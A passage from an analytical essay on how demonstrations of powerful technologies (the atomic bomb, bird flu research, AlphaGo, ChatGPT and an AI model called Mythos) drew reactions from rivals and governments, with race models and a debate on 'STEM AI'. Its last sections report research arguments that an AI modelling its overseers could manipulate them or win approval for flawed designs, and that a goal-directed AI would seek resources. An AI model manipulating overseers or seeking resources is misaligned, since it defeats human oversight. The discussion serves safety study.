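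Mythos probably also had only a modest effect as proof that AI could find flaws, since a company already finding hundreds of them with AI hardly needed that proof. The news more likely led Chinese officials to place a higher value on success, much as Hiroshima did in Moscow. Reports of anxiety in Beijing fit this explanation, but they come from anonymous sources and concern plans that officials had not carried out.

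Rival systems were coming in any case. Anthropic wrote on 2 June that it expected many other companies to have models in Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months. Jie Tang, founder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, predicted a Chinese one before the first quarter of 2027. China had been trying to lead the world in AI since its 2017 plan. Keeping Mythos private may have slowed rival developers, because they could not train their own models on its answers.

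The American directive is harder to explain. The immediate cause was the public release of Fable 5 and Amazon's report about it, so the April announcement may have played no part. But Anthropic says that GPT-5.5 and several other models could do what the report described, and the government did not restrict those models. If Anthropic is right, the reported behaviour can't be the whole reason for the directive. Unlike the other models, Fable 5 was built on a system that its maker had called too dangerous to release.

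It also differed in coming from a company the administration disliked. The Pentagon dispute began before Mythos and may have made officials quicker to act or less willing to call first. But they soon pressed Anthropic's main rival too. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited the 26 June release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. This suggests that concern about the technology was real and that the dispute was at most a secondary motive. Nobody has published private records that would settle the matter.

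The secrecy may also have helped diplomacy. Just Security predicted in the spring that Mythos would push Chinese companies to race harder and give their government more reason to negotiate. Beijing wanted a "win-win" tone at the AI talks expected before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on 24 September, and Asia Times reported that the risks of advanced AI would be near the top of the agenda. But Bloomberg's sources described Mythos as one more source of tension before the summit, so its net effect is unclear.

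### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Much of the response was what Anthropic had asked for. Access to the model grew from about 50 organisations in April to about 200 in June, and in October the company opened its advanced cyber tools to qualified security teams through a three-level access scheme. This was a small start, since Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will eventually need such tools.

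Officials wanted to test the models, as Anthropic had hoped. In the June settlement, the company promised the government earlier access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help examine them.

The partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. The cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times the usual number of patches into one release.

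Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Human experts had checked 1,752 of these, confirmed that about 91 per cent were real, and agreed with the severity rating for about 62 per cent. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

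Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months after the launch. The company had counted 26,153 findings and forwarded roughly a tenth of them. Only 202, or 0.8 per cent of the total, were listed as fixed, fewer than the 245 it had withdrawn. Among findings with both ratings, Claude had rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3 per cent that way. The ledger's count of fixes also differed from the one on Anthropic's own dashboard, which showed 421 flaws patched.

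Garrity's employer sells information about software flaws, so it competes to some extent with Anthropic's project. The ledger also leaves out much of the benefit. It lists fewer fixes than Mozilla alone made to Firefox, so it can't include everything that partners repaired in their own products. But Anthropic's own account matches Garrity's central point that AI had made flaws easy to find, while people still had to check the findings, write the patches and persuade users to install them.

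### Restriction and resilience

The Stimson Center's essay, published the day before the controls ended, argues that both Anthropic and the government had learned the wrong lesson from Mythos. It says they were focusing on who could use the model and neglecting the weaknesses that made it dangerous. Restricting access would work only briefly, it argues, because openly available models were an estimated six to nine months behind the best private ones. That time would be better used to speed up patching and strengthen systems. Stimson notes that the administration had instead proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget.

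Stimson's second complaint is that restricted access lets a few companies and American agencies decide who may use the best tools. The June directive showed other countries that Washington could cut them off at any moment, which Stimson thinks may lead some of them to choose Chinese AI. That would work against Anthropic's aim of keeping the United States and its allies ahead. European governments had already been asking why a private American company was making decisions so important to their security.

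The figures on patching support Stimson's view of where the main difficulty lies. There is less evidence that restriction took anything away from resilience. The executive order was mainly about defence, Glasswing existed to get flaws fixed, and an 18-day directive took lawyers' time but little money. The administration was cutting the cybersecurity agency while restricting Mythos, but Stimson does not show that one led to the other, and officials might have proposed the same cuts without Mythos.

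The case for restriction is that even a short delay was valuable in the spring of 2026. Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, reports that 99 per cent of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched on the day of the announcement. Releasing the model that day would have given every criminal group the means to find and exploit these flaws. Maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw once they knew about it, so a few months' head start could protect the most important systems. Stimson accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind.

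The head start was incomplete and short. Goldstein predicted in April that attempts to contain such capabilities would probably fail, and within weeks at least one unauthorised group had gained access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's suppliers. Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after the announcement, relying on safeguards instead of secrecy. Large companies with their own security teams could use those weeks well. Schools, hospitals and small utilities often run old systems for which nobody writes patches any more, so a longer delay would have helped them little without money to replace the equipment.

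## What the cases share and where they differ

The six demonstrations ranged from a bomb that destroyed a city to a win at a board game, and the reactions varied as widely. Times in the table are counted from the demonstration unless the entry gives another starting point.

| Demonstration | Intended response | Actual reaction | Already under way | Time to first reaction | Evidence of cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
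| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Japan's surrender; for Byrnes, also Soviet concessions | Soviet crash programme | Small Soviet project, since 1942 | 2 weeks after Hiroshima | Good: timing and a sudden jump in scale, but no stated motive |
| Bird flu experiments, 2011 | Better surveillance and vaccines | Request to withhold details, research pause, new rules | A 2007 list of worrying experiments | 3 months after the first conference talk | Strong for the 2012 rules, weak for the 2026 ban |
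| Sulphur balloons, 2022 | Public debate and more cooling | Mexico's announcement of a ban | Opposition in other countries | 20 days after the first press report | Very strong: the announcement names the company |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Interest in DeepMind's general methods | China's national AI plan | Plans by ministries, cities and companies | Weeks for a military workshop, 4 months for approval to draft the plan | Moderate for timing, weak for content |
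| ChatGPT, 2022 | Gradual adaptation without an unsafe race | Google's "code red" and merged laboratories | Google's and Baidu's own language models | About 3 weeks | Strong for launch dates, weak for the total speed-up |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Repaired software, official help, an American lead | Executive order, export directive, Chinese talk of deterrence | 360's own flaw-finding tools | 8 weeks for the order; the directive came 3 days after Fable 5's release | Good for the order, mixed for the directive, weak for Chinese tools |

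In most of the cases, at least some of those who reacted had already been working towards the action they took. The clearest exceptions are Mexico, which does not seem to have been preparing a ban, and the Trump administration, which had been removing restrictions on AI. Earlier work helps explain why the first reactions came so quickly, since Stalin could not have planned a nuclear industry in two weeks without it.

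An audience's choice to copy or restrict depended largely on its power over the demonstrator. Governments restricted those they could regulate, such as virologists with American grants, balloonists on Mexican soil and an AI company in San Francisco. Stalin could not halt the Manhattan Project, and Google could not halt ChatGPT, so they built their own versions. Mythos drew both reactions because the US government could give Anthropic orders, while the Chinese government could not.

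### When a demonstration brings in a rival

The same demonstration can start one programme and merely speed up another. Suppose a government values success at 100 and a programme costs 30. If the government puts its chance of success at 10 per cent, the expected return is 10, so it stays out. If a rival's demonstration then raises that estimate to 90 per cent, the expected return rises to 90 and the government enters.

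The break-even point is 30 per cent. A government that already put its chance of success at 40 per cent would have entered anyway, so the demonstration can change only the speed and scale of its programme. Suppose it could also choose a crash programme, which costs 60 but delivers early enough to make success worth 150. At 40 per cent, the ordinary programme gains 10 and the crash programme breaks even. If the demonstration raises the government's estimate to 90 per cent, the ordinary programme gains 60 and the crash programme 75, so the government switches. The Soviet Union was roughly in this position in August 1945.

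This arithmetic explains the reaction to Hiroshima better than the reaction to Truman's announcement in January 1950 that America would build a hydrogen bomb. The announcement was not evidence that such a bomb would work, but it prompted Beria to act within weeks because the Soviet Union now faced the prospect of an enemy that had one.

Fear of the leader therefore needs its own term. Let *L* be the loss that a rival expects if the leader has the capability and it does not, and let *r* be the probability that the leader has it or soon will. If the rival's own success would remove this loss, success is worth *V* + *rL* instead of *V*. With a chance of success *p* and a cost *C*, the programme is worthwhile when:

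*p* × (*V* + *rL*) > *C*

A government might put its chance of success at 25 per cent and expect a loss of 40. If it thinks the leader has only a one in ten chance of getting the weapon, its expected return is 26 and it stays out. If an announcement convinces it that the leader will certainly have the weapon, the expected return rises to 35 and it enters, even though its estimate of its own chance of success has not changed.

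A demonstration usually raises *p* and *r* together, and the two multiply. A feared loss of 40 adds 4 to the expected return of a government with a 10 per cent chance of success, but 36 at a 90 per cent chance. Withholding the method can hold down *p* but not *r* or *L*, which reassurance would have to reduce if the security dilemma is driving the rival. A leader can also raise *r* by openly racing. One of the main objections to a national race for advanced AI in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

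A demonstration may also discourage a rival by reducing what the rival can win. If the leader's success leaves a latecomer only 30 of the original 100, even a 90 per cent chance of success gives an expected return of 27, which is less than the programme costs. This can happen in a market where the first company keeps nearly all the customers. Google and Baidu evidently did not think the chatbot market worked this way.

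Authorities decide on restrictions differently. They weigh the expected harm against the damage the restriction would do, and they often suffer little of that damage themselves. Mexico had almost no outdoor geoengineering to lose, so a modest worry was enough to prompt a restriction. The Trump administration had much more at stake in American AI, and it withdrew its directive against Anthropic after 18 days.

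### What the formal models add

The example covers the decision to enter the race, but economists and AI researchers have mostly modelled how carefully competitors behave once they are racing.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

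A large *μ* means that skill matters more than risk-taking, because a team can gain at most one point by abandoning safety altogether. The model compares three situations: no team knows any capability, including its own; each knows only its own; or everyone knows everything. For two teams, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Maximum capability (*μ*) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
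|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row. A team that trims its safety slightly improves its chance of winning but raises the risk of disaster if it wins. When no team knows its strength, each thinks it has an even chance of winning anyway, so it has a lot to lose by cutting corners. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning with proper precautions, so it has less reason to take them.

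Learning rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak teams, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader cuts corners whenever the second team is close behind. At high levels of *μ*, a close race is more likely than one in which every team is weak, so publishing capabilities raises the risk. With less enmity and a low *μ*, publishing them can lower it, as in the third row.

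In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They kept most of the set-up, with two states instead of several teams, but let the weaker one sometimes win. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability:

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race, or how reliably the side in the lead wins. A side with a lead of 0.2 wins about 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, about 77 per cent when it is 6, and about 98 per cent when it is 20.

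Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In the example they plot, with an enmity of 0.9, the two are equally risky at a decisiveness of about 6. Below that level, states are safer knowing each other's strength, because some discover that they are far apart in strength and compete less, while those that are close gain little by cutting corners.

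Learning a rival's capability raises the risk when the rivals are close, a small lead nearly guarantees victory, and each would hate to lose. It lowers the risk when the gap is wide enough to make catching up hopeless, or when luck matters so much that neither side gains much from haste. The effect of a wide gap also depends on how hostile the rivals are. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a trailing side that is only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a wider gap increases the risk when hostility is high.

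The space race and the missile race illustrate the model. In October 1957 the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, and the United States, which was close behind, hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. Also in October 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", without showing any. The boast was meant to discourage the Americans, but they believed they were far behind, could not check, and built missiles as fast as they could. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

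Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might not have taken this risky course if Khrushchev had proved his claims. This seems doubtful, because a government that reacted so strongly to one satellite would hardly have relaxed on seeing hundreds of real missiles. The two examples are also hard to separate, because Sputnik was launched on a version of the same missile. Still, the missile race shows that withholding proof can let a rival imagine something worse.

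*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested related behaviour in people, who chose between safe and unsafe development under three levels of maximum private risk. According to the title, falling behind drove the unsafe choices. A laboratory game is very different from a cabinet decision, but Google's behaviour looks similar, since it reportedly sped up its product reviews after ChatGPT.

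The models fit some of the six cases much better than others. They assume that everyone is already racing, that capabilities are fixed and that an accident would hurt all sides equally. These assumptions describe competing AI laboratories reasonably well but are a poor fit for Moscow in 1945, where the main danger was the finished weapon. The models do not apply to Mexico at all. Decisiveness is also hard to measure, even afterwards, and what matters is how decisive the competitors believe the race to be. Google's managers in December 2022 may have thought that the first good chatbot would take the whole search market, but four years later several companies were sharing the lead.

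### India's nuclear test of 1974

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan. The government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion that might be useful in mining and earth-moving, and denied that it intended to make weapons. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied on a promise of peaceful use. Very few people took part in the decision and they left few records, so the stated aim may not have been the real one.

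A rival sped up its existing programme, and governments with power over India restricted it, as one would expect if the six cases are a guide.

Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's leader, told a meeting of scientists in January 1972 that he wanted a bomb, more than two years before the Indian test. Pakistan had lost a war with India only weeks earlier, and with it the territory that became Bangladesh. The test made Pakistan's existing programme more urgent. It probably also helped prompt Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, to write to Bhutto a few months later and offer to help enrich uranium. Khan eventually took stolen centrifuge designs home.

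Pakistan learned little from India's 1974 test about whether a bomb was possible, since five countries had already exploded one. India had shown that a poor country could do it with a civilian reactor, which may have raised Pakistan's estimate of its own chances a little, but Pakistan reacted mostly out of fear. The link between Indian testing and Pakistan's response is much clearer in 1998, when India began testing again on 11 May and Pakistan, which by then had weapons ready, held its first tests 17 days later.

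India's nuclear test showed the countries that exported nuclear technology that their civilian exports could be used to make an explosive. Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation with India within days. In 1975 seven supplier governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London, and in 1978 they published common export rules. The group became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. An earlier committee had been drawing up a list of controlled items since 1971, so the test probably mattered mainly because it got governments to go further and brought in France, which had stayed out of the committee.

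These export rules were a serious setback to India's stated aim of using nuclear technology peacefully. India had trouble buying such technology until 2008, when the suppliers made an exception for it. If the government mainly wanted prestige at home or the option of a weapon, it may have found the setback acceptable.

### The reconstructed 1918 flu virus

In October 2005, American scientists announced that they had rebuilt the 1918 flu virus, which had killed perhaps 50 million people. A team led by Jeffery Taubenberger had pieced together its genes from victims' preserved tissue, including that of a woman buried in frozen ground in Alaska. Terrence Tumpey then produced live virus in a secure laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *Science* published the reconstruction, and *Nature* published the last of the gene sequences.

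The conditions for a moratorium were present. The virus had caused one of the worst pandemics in history, it killed mice quickly, and its full genetic sequence was public. Some prominent critics called publication extremely foolish. But the government's biosecurity board, which objected to the ferret papers six years later, unanimously supported publication. The main restriction that followed was narrow. Within weeks, the government added the rebuilt virus to its list of dangerous agents, so that only registered laboratories could keep it.

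The danger of the virus itself does not explain the difference, since the 1918 virus had a far worse record than the ferret strains. But descendants of the 1918 virus had left many people with some immunity to it, and experiments had suggested that existing drugs would work against it. Nobody could say either with confidence about a new form of H5N1.

The circumstances of the announcements also differed. A federal agency had done the work in its own laboratory, and the papers appeared while Washington was planning to spend billions of dollars preparing for a possible flu pandemic, so officials already wanted what the scientists were offering. In 2011, Fouchier described his work in alarming terms before the board gave its advice, and by then the board had spent years thinking about experiments that might go wrong.

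Two flu cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations, but they show that a frightening capability does not reliably produce a moratorium, even in the same field, with the same two journals and the same advisory board.

### Cases people remember

Five of the six cases are well known partly because something dramatic followed, and India's test is a standard example of a demonstration that backfired. The six cases are therefore a poor guide to how often demonstrations backfire. A writer could easily find the same six whether 2 or 20 in every 100 demonstrations backfired.

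The features these cases share may be equally common among forgotten demonstrations. Nearly every important technology has several groups working on it, so an earlier rival programme does not distinguish the demonstrations that will cause trouble. Deterrence is even easier to miss, because a government that quietly drops its own plans after seeing a rival's success may leave no decree or budget for a historian to find.

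Comparisons within a single case avoid part of this problem, because the rivals and the technology stay the same. Secret reports of the coming Trinity test coincided with a request for only 400 more Soviet staff, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima led to a crash programme. The American thermonuclear test of 1952 had less effect in Moscow than Truman's announcement two years earlier. Google presented its language model LaMDA in 2021 without setting off anything like the rush that followed ChatGPT.

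In each pair, the event that people in charge of money could easily understand drew the stronger reaction. There are only a handful of pairs, and other things changed between the events. For instance, Germany had surrendered by August 1945, and language models had improved by late 2022. Still, these comparisons are better evidence than a longer list of famous backfires.

### What a demonstrator can control

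A demonstrator can choose whom to tell first, how much to reveal and what to offer along with the news, but it can't control a rival's fears or a government's politics.

Telling the authorities about a demonstration first gives them time to prepare and makes them less likely to learn of it from a newspaper, as Mexico seems to have done. But it does not guarantee their support. Harvard's geoengineering team consulted for years, and Sweden still stopped its test flight. It may also matter which authorities hear first. Anthropic briefed American officials about Mythos and turned away a Chinese think tank, and each government reacted partly to how Anthropic had treated it.

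Withholding detail protects only the method, and it may make agreements harder to keep. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies that have agreed to pace their work but can see a rival's capabilities only after a delay. A longer delay lets a cheating company build a bigger lead before anyone responds, which makes cheating more tempting. So even a company that hides its strongest models for good safety reasons gives its competitors a reason to suspect it.

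The Franck Report proposed that America demonstrate the bomb and offer to renounce it. *The IAEA Solution*, which presents a model from the research organisation GovAI, examines a different bargain, in which a laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement if both sides gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. When the benefit of coming first is large, however, the pact works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard. India's test shows one way such a bargain can fail. Canada had supplied a reactor in exchange for a promise of peaceful use, and India could claim that an explosion was peaceful.

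A defence is easier to offer than a treaty because people can use it without trusting its supplier, as Chinese users of software patched through Glasswing already do.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) is unusually explicit about all three choices.

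The companies had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also pointed to an existing defence, post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer standards for resisting future quantum computers. It relies on different mathematics without the same weaknesses. Both companies promised to move their own systems to it in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later, and to strengthen the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop attacks.

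The statement came at the end of ten confused days. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) traces their beginning to a different and much less serious discovery. In November Anthropic had privately shown several cryptographers a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. On 26 November *Nature* published a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough. A website for a new Cryptography Incident Review Group then appeared, listing eminent members and promising a statement.

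The group existed to give calm advice, but news of its existence fed the rumours. When Anthropic published the attack on 30 November, the group found no practical break in any standard in use. People had mistaken preparation for evidence of a disaster. Secrecy can also reveal information in this way. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

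The more serious news came on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the most sensitive American networks, urged their operators to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography at once. According to its announcement, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting systems in use, and these added to a "significant threat". On the same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

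Both statements can be true, since military equipment may stay in service for decades and a bank customer mainly cares about this week. But they were hard to interpret together. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed and told people to assume that the problem affected RSA and elliptic curves, two of the most widely used types of encryption. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) notes that Prince then retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidance.

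Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell to a two-year low on Thursday 3 December, while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Both moves came before the joint statement, so they can't be a reaction to it. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies and the administration coordinated their statements on the Saturday to calm people. One official assured the public that nobody needed to hoard food. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the NSA had briefed, had by then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and posed no immediate threat.

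The NSA withheld the names of the algorithms, but experts still tried to guess them. Within hours of the advisory, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from its wording that a common size of elliptic curve was probably broken or much weaker than thought. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, relied partly on which algorithms the agency still accepted as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency's 2025 guidance already preferred those algorithms, so the advisory might have listed them even without a new attack.

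Whoever is right, attackers now know there is something to find, and they have a plausible idea of where to look. In the terms of the worked example, a codebreaking agency that thought such an attack had a 10 per cent chance of success may now think the chance is much higher. It may also fear that the Americans can already read its messages. The companies' promise to keep the method secret does not address that fear and may strengthen it.

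Chinese researchers were working on related problems before the warning. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a 30 November study that credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 weaknesses in proposed Chinese standards, 25 of them critical. These were experimental systems, and finding a mistake in a new proposal is generally easier than breaking a standard that has survived decades of attack. Even so, any Chinese success against current encryption in 2027 will be hard to blame on the December statement.

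The companies present such competition as a reason to keep looking for weaknesses. They cite Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-founded a company that sells encryption products. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution in disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing research, since nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The virologists of 2012 wanted a similar distinction between disclosure and research but did not get it. Cryptographers are in a stronger position because they can replace a broken system with a better one that already exists, whereas a vaccine against a new virus has to be developed, tested and manufactured.

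The replacement is limited too, because it can't protect messages that someone has already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. If foreign agencies responded to the news by recording more while they still could, this would work against the companies' aim, and the public would probably not find out for years.

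## Whether an AI that does not model people could foresee such reactions

The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 were found through mathematics, but announcing them well required some idea of how spies, bankers and journalists would respond. Some AI safety researchers have proposed building advanced AI that is very good at mathematics, science and engineering but has no understanding of people. Such an AI might make similar discoveries without foreseeing the trouble that announcing them could cause.

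### The case for an AI without human models

In the essay "Thoughts on Human Models" (2019), the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant called for more work on AI that has no human model, meaning an internal representation of how people think, feel and act. The human models they had in mind were mainly those in systems that infer people's wishes from their statements, behaviour or approval.

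Kumar and Garrabrant worried mainly about checking an AI's work. Suppose a city asks a powerful AI to design its transport system, and the engineers who examine the design like it. If the AI knows nothing about people, the engineers' approval is fairly strong evidence that the design is good. If the AI has a detailed model of the engineers, it may instead have found a design that appeals to them, which can be easier than finding one that works. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, so that a high mark no longer shows much knowledge. Removing the human model reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because engineers who keep rejecting designs with visible faults will eventually favour systems whose faults they can't see.

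A good psychological model would also help an AI manipulate its overseers, because the AI could infer which mistakes they were likely to make. Such a model could also make programming errors more dangerous. In 2019, OpenAI described a mild example in which a bug reversed a language model's reward during training while the researchers were asleep. The researchers had told human raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the language model learned to produce nothing else. A system that knew nothing about the raters' preferences could not have failed in this way.

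Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) turns the idea into a specific proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, then use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to make sure it was not modeling anything else. Hubinger suggests that such an AI could cure major illnesses or develop nanotechnology, and might even give its owners a decisive strategic advantage, which would let them invest heavily in making other kinds of AI safe.

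Hubinger also sees serious problems with STEM AI. A model that considers only technical problems could still create other models that consider more. And STEM AI could not help researchers make later systems safe, since that work involves thinking about people, so it might make advanced AI easier to build without making it any safer.

Owners who hope for a decisive advantage from unveiling a powerful new technology will gain time for safety research only if their rivals don't start racing them and their own government doesn't take the technology away. The proposal does not discuss these reactions, although its AI would be poorly equipped to warn the owners about them.

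### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who later worked at DeepMind, doubted that an AI could be useful without modeling people. He argued that people want only a tiny fraction of the things an AI could do, and that each bit of information about their wishes halves the number of possibilities. An AI needs many such bits to be very useful, so a very useful AI would already know a lot about people.

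Shah also thought the approach would matter only in unusual circumstances, such as if the world coordinated very strongly, or if a single developer got far ahead and used its AI to carry out a plan that settled the future of the technology. But that developer's AI could not consider how society would respond to its actions, so Shah concluded that it would probably be limited to contributing a specific capability, such as a new technology, to plans that people had devised.

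Participants in a 2021 discussion between Garrabrant and Shah disagreed about how useful such a power would be. One thought that someone who invented nuclear weapons in 1800 could probably have used them to gain great influence over the world. Shah found this hard to imagine unless the inventor already belonged to a major power, and another participant could see no way to do it without enormous destruction. The argument was about what other people would do once they knew of the weapon, so physics could not have settled it.

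By then Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed. Overseers might learn to tell whether an AI is thinking about physics or about people. If they allow it to think about people, they have the much harder task of telling whether it is trying to help or manipulate them. Shah agreed that this was harder but was more optimistic about oversight. Shah also expected a STEM AI to become more dangerous as it grew far more intelligent than people. If it had goals, it would have reason to seek resources, and it could learn about people quickly when they stood in its way.

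Garrabrant thought there was only a small chance that AI without human models could bring about a safe future, but he defended the idea as neglected and worth investigating. Shah's objection about usefulness seems right for most commercial purposes but is weaker for problems that people can specify exactly, such as proving a theorem.

### The argument against foresight

Shah's point about society's response can be put as a short argument:

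1. Reactions to a demonstration depend on people's beliefs, fears and institutions.
2. An AI without a human model represents none of these.
3. Such an AI therefore cannot foresee the reactions.

Reactions depend on physical facts as well as on beliefs, fears and institutions. For example, a shortage of uranium delayed the Soviet bomb, and Soviet leaders could not have ended the shortage overnight, however afraid they were.

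A forecaster can sometimes predict behaviour without representing the beliefs behind it. An insurer can estimate how many customers will crash their cars next year without knowing what they are thinking, because it has records of millions of drivers. A long list of past demonstrations and their consequences might allow similar forecasts, but an AI trained only on science would not have one. Nobody else has a good list either, since people mostly remember the demonstrations that had dramatic results.

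Moreover, an AI trained on science would probably represent something about people. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that even abstract puzzles contain traces of whoever set them. The designer of a transport system has to know when people travel. Physics journals show which problems governments will pay to solve, and Flerov inferred the American bomb project from a gap in them. But he already knew that governments hide weapons research, and an AI that did not know this might notice the gap without inferring anything from it. Filtering the training material more strictly would remove more of these traces, but also a good deal of useful engineering.

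The most capable AI of 2026 is not an AI that ignores people. The systems that solved famous mathematical problems that year were language models, which learn from all kinds of human writing. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, is much closer to a STEM-only AI, but it does only one kind of work. A developer who insisted on a general STEM AI might have to give up training on all kinds of human writing, the method that has worked best.

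An AI that represented nothing about people might still foresee something about their reactions. A rival's response depends partly on largely technical questions, such as whether it can copy the technology, how long that would take and what it would cost. The response also depends on whether the rival wants to copy it, which is a question about people.

### What technical knowledge could have predicted

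The atomic bomb is the most favourable case for a STEM AI. Such an AI could have worked out from the scientific literature of 1940 that physicists in several countries understood fission. It could have calculated how much uranium or plutonium a bomb needed, what kind of plants would produce it, and how quickly a well-funded team could build them. From these results, it could have derived much of the Franck Report's forecast that others might overcome the American head start in three or four years.

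However, assuming a well-funded team leaves out a large part of the problem. Engineering can show what a country could do if it gave the bomb priority over nearly everything else, but not whether a government whose country lay in ruins would choose to do so. General Groves's forecast went wrong partly for this reason.

An AI could also have estimated how much the explosion revealed, but only by comparing it with what scientists had published. That estimate would have described Kurchatov's position quite well, but not Beria's, because Beria distrusted his own scientists and spies.

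In other cases, a technical assessment would have been misleading. An AI that expected reactions in proportion to physical effects would have predicted no reaction to Make Sunsets' balloons, but Mexico announced a national ban.

The reaction to AlphaGo would have been even harder for an AI that does not model people to foresee. A technical analysis of the program would have been the same in every country, so it could not have explained why the match mattered so much more in China than in the United States.

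The bird flu experiments are a more mixed case. A good biological model might have shown why existing immunity made the reconstructed 1918 virus less alarming than its history suggested. A STEM AI could also have predicted what would happen to the ferrets, but not how a newspaper would report a scientist's remark about one of the most dangerous viruses anyone could make.

People with an ordinary understanding of other people also have a poor record of predicting reactions. OpenAI's staff badly underestimated how many people would use ChatGPT. Talati did better with the balloons, predicting calls for restrictions before Mexico had reacted. Understanding people therefore makes such forecasts possible but not reliable, and it would be unfair to expect perfect foresight from an AI.

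### States as rational players

A compromise would be to teach the AI game theory but no psychology. It would treat each government or company as an abstract player that has resources, goals and estimates of what will succeed, and that chooses the action with the highest expected return. The earlier arithmetic about when a rival joins a race works this way.

| Demonstration | What a rational-player model might predict | What it would miss |
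|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | A state that fears American power speeds up its own programme | Beria's distrust, which made a public explosion so persuasive |
| Bird flu experiments, 2011 | Officials restrict risky work when others bear most of the cost | The effect of alarming descriptions |
| Sulphur balloons, 2022 | A country with no geoengineering industry loses little by banning it | Anger at a foreign company that had not asked permission |
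| AlphaGo, 2016 | Little reaction, since the match gave nobody new power | The importance of Go in China |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | A search company defends its market | How much people would like talking to a chatbot |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Rivals want an equivalent, and governments want control of access | The quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon |

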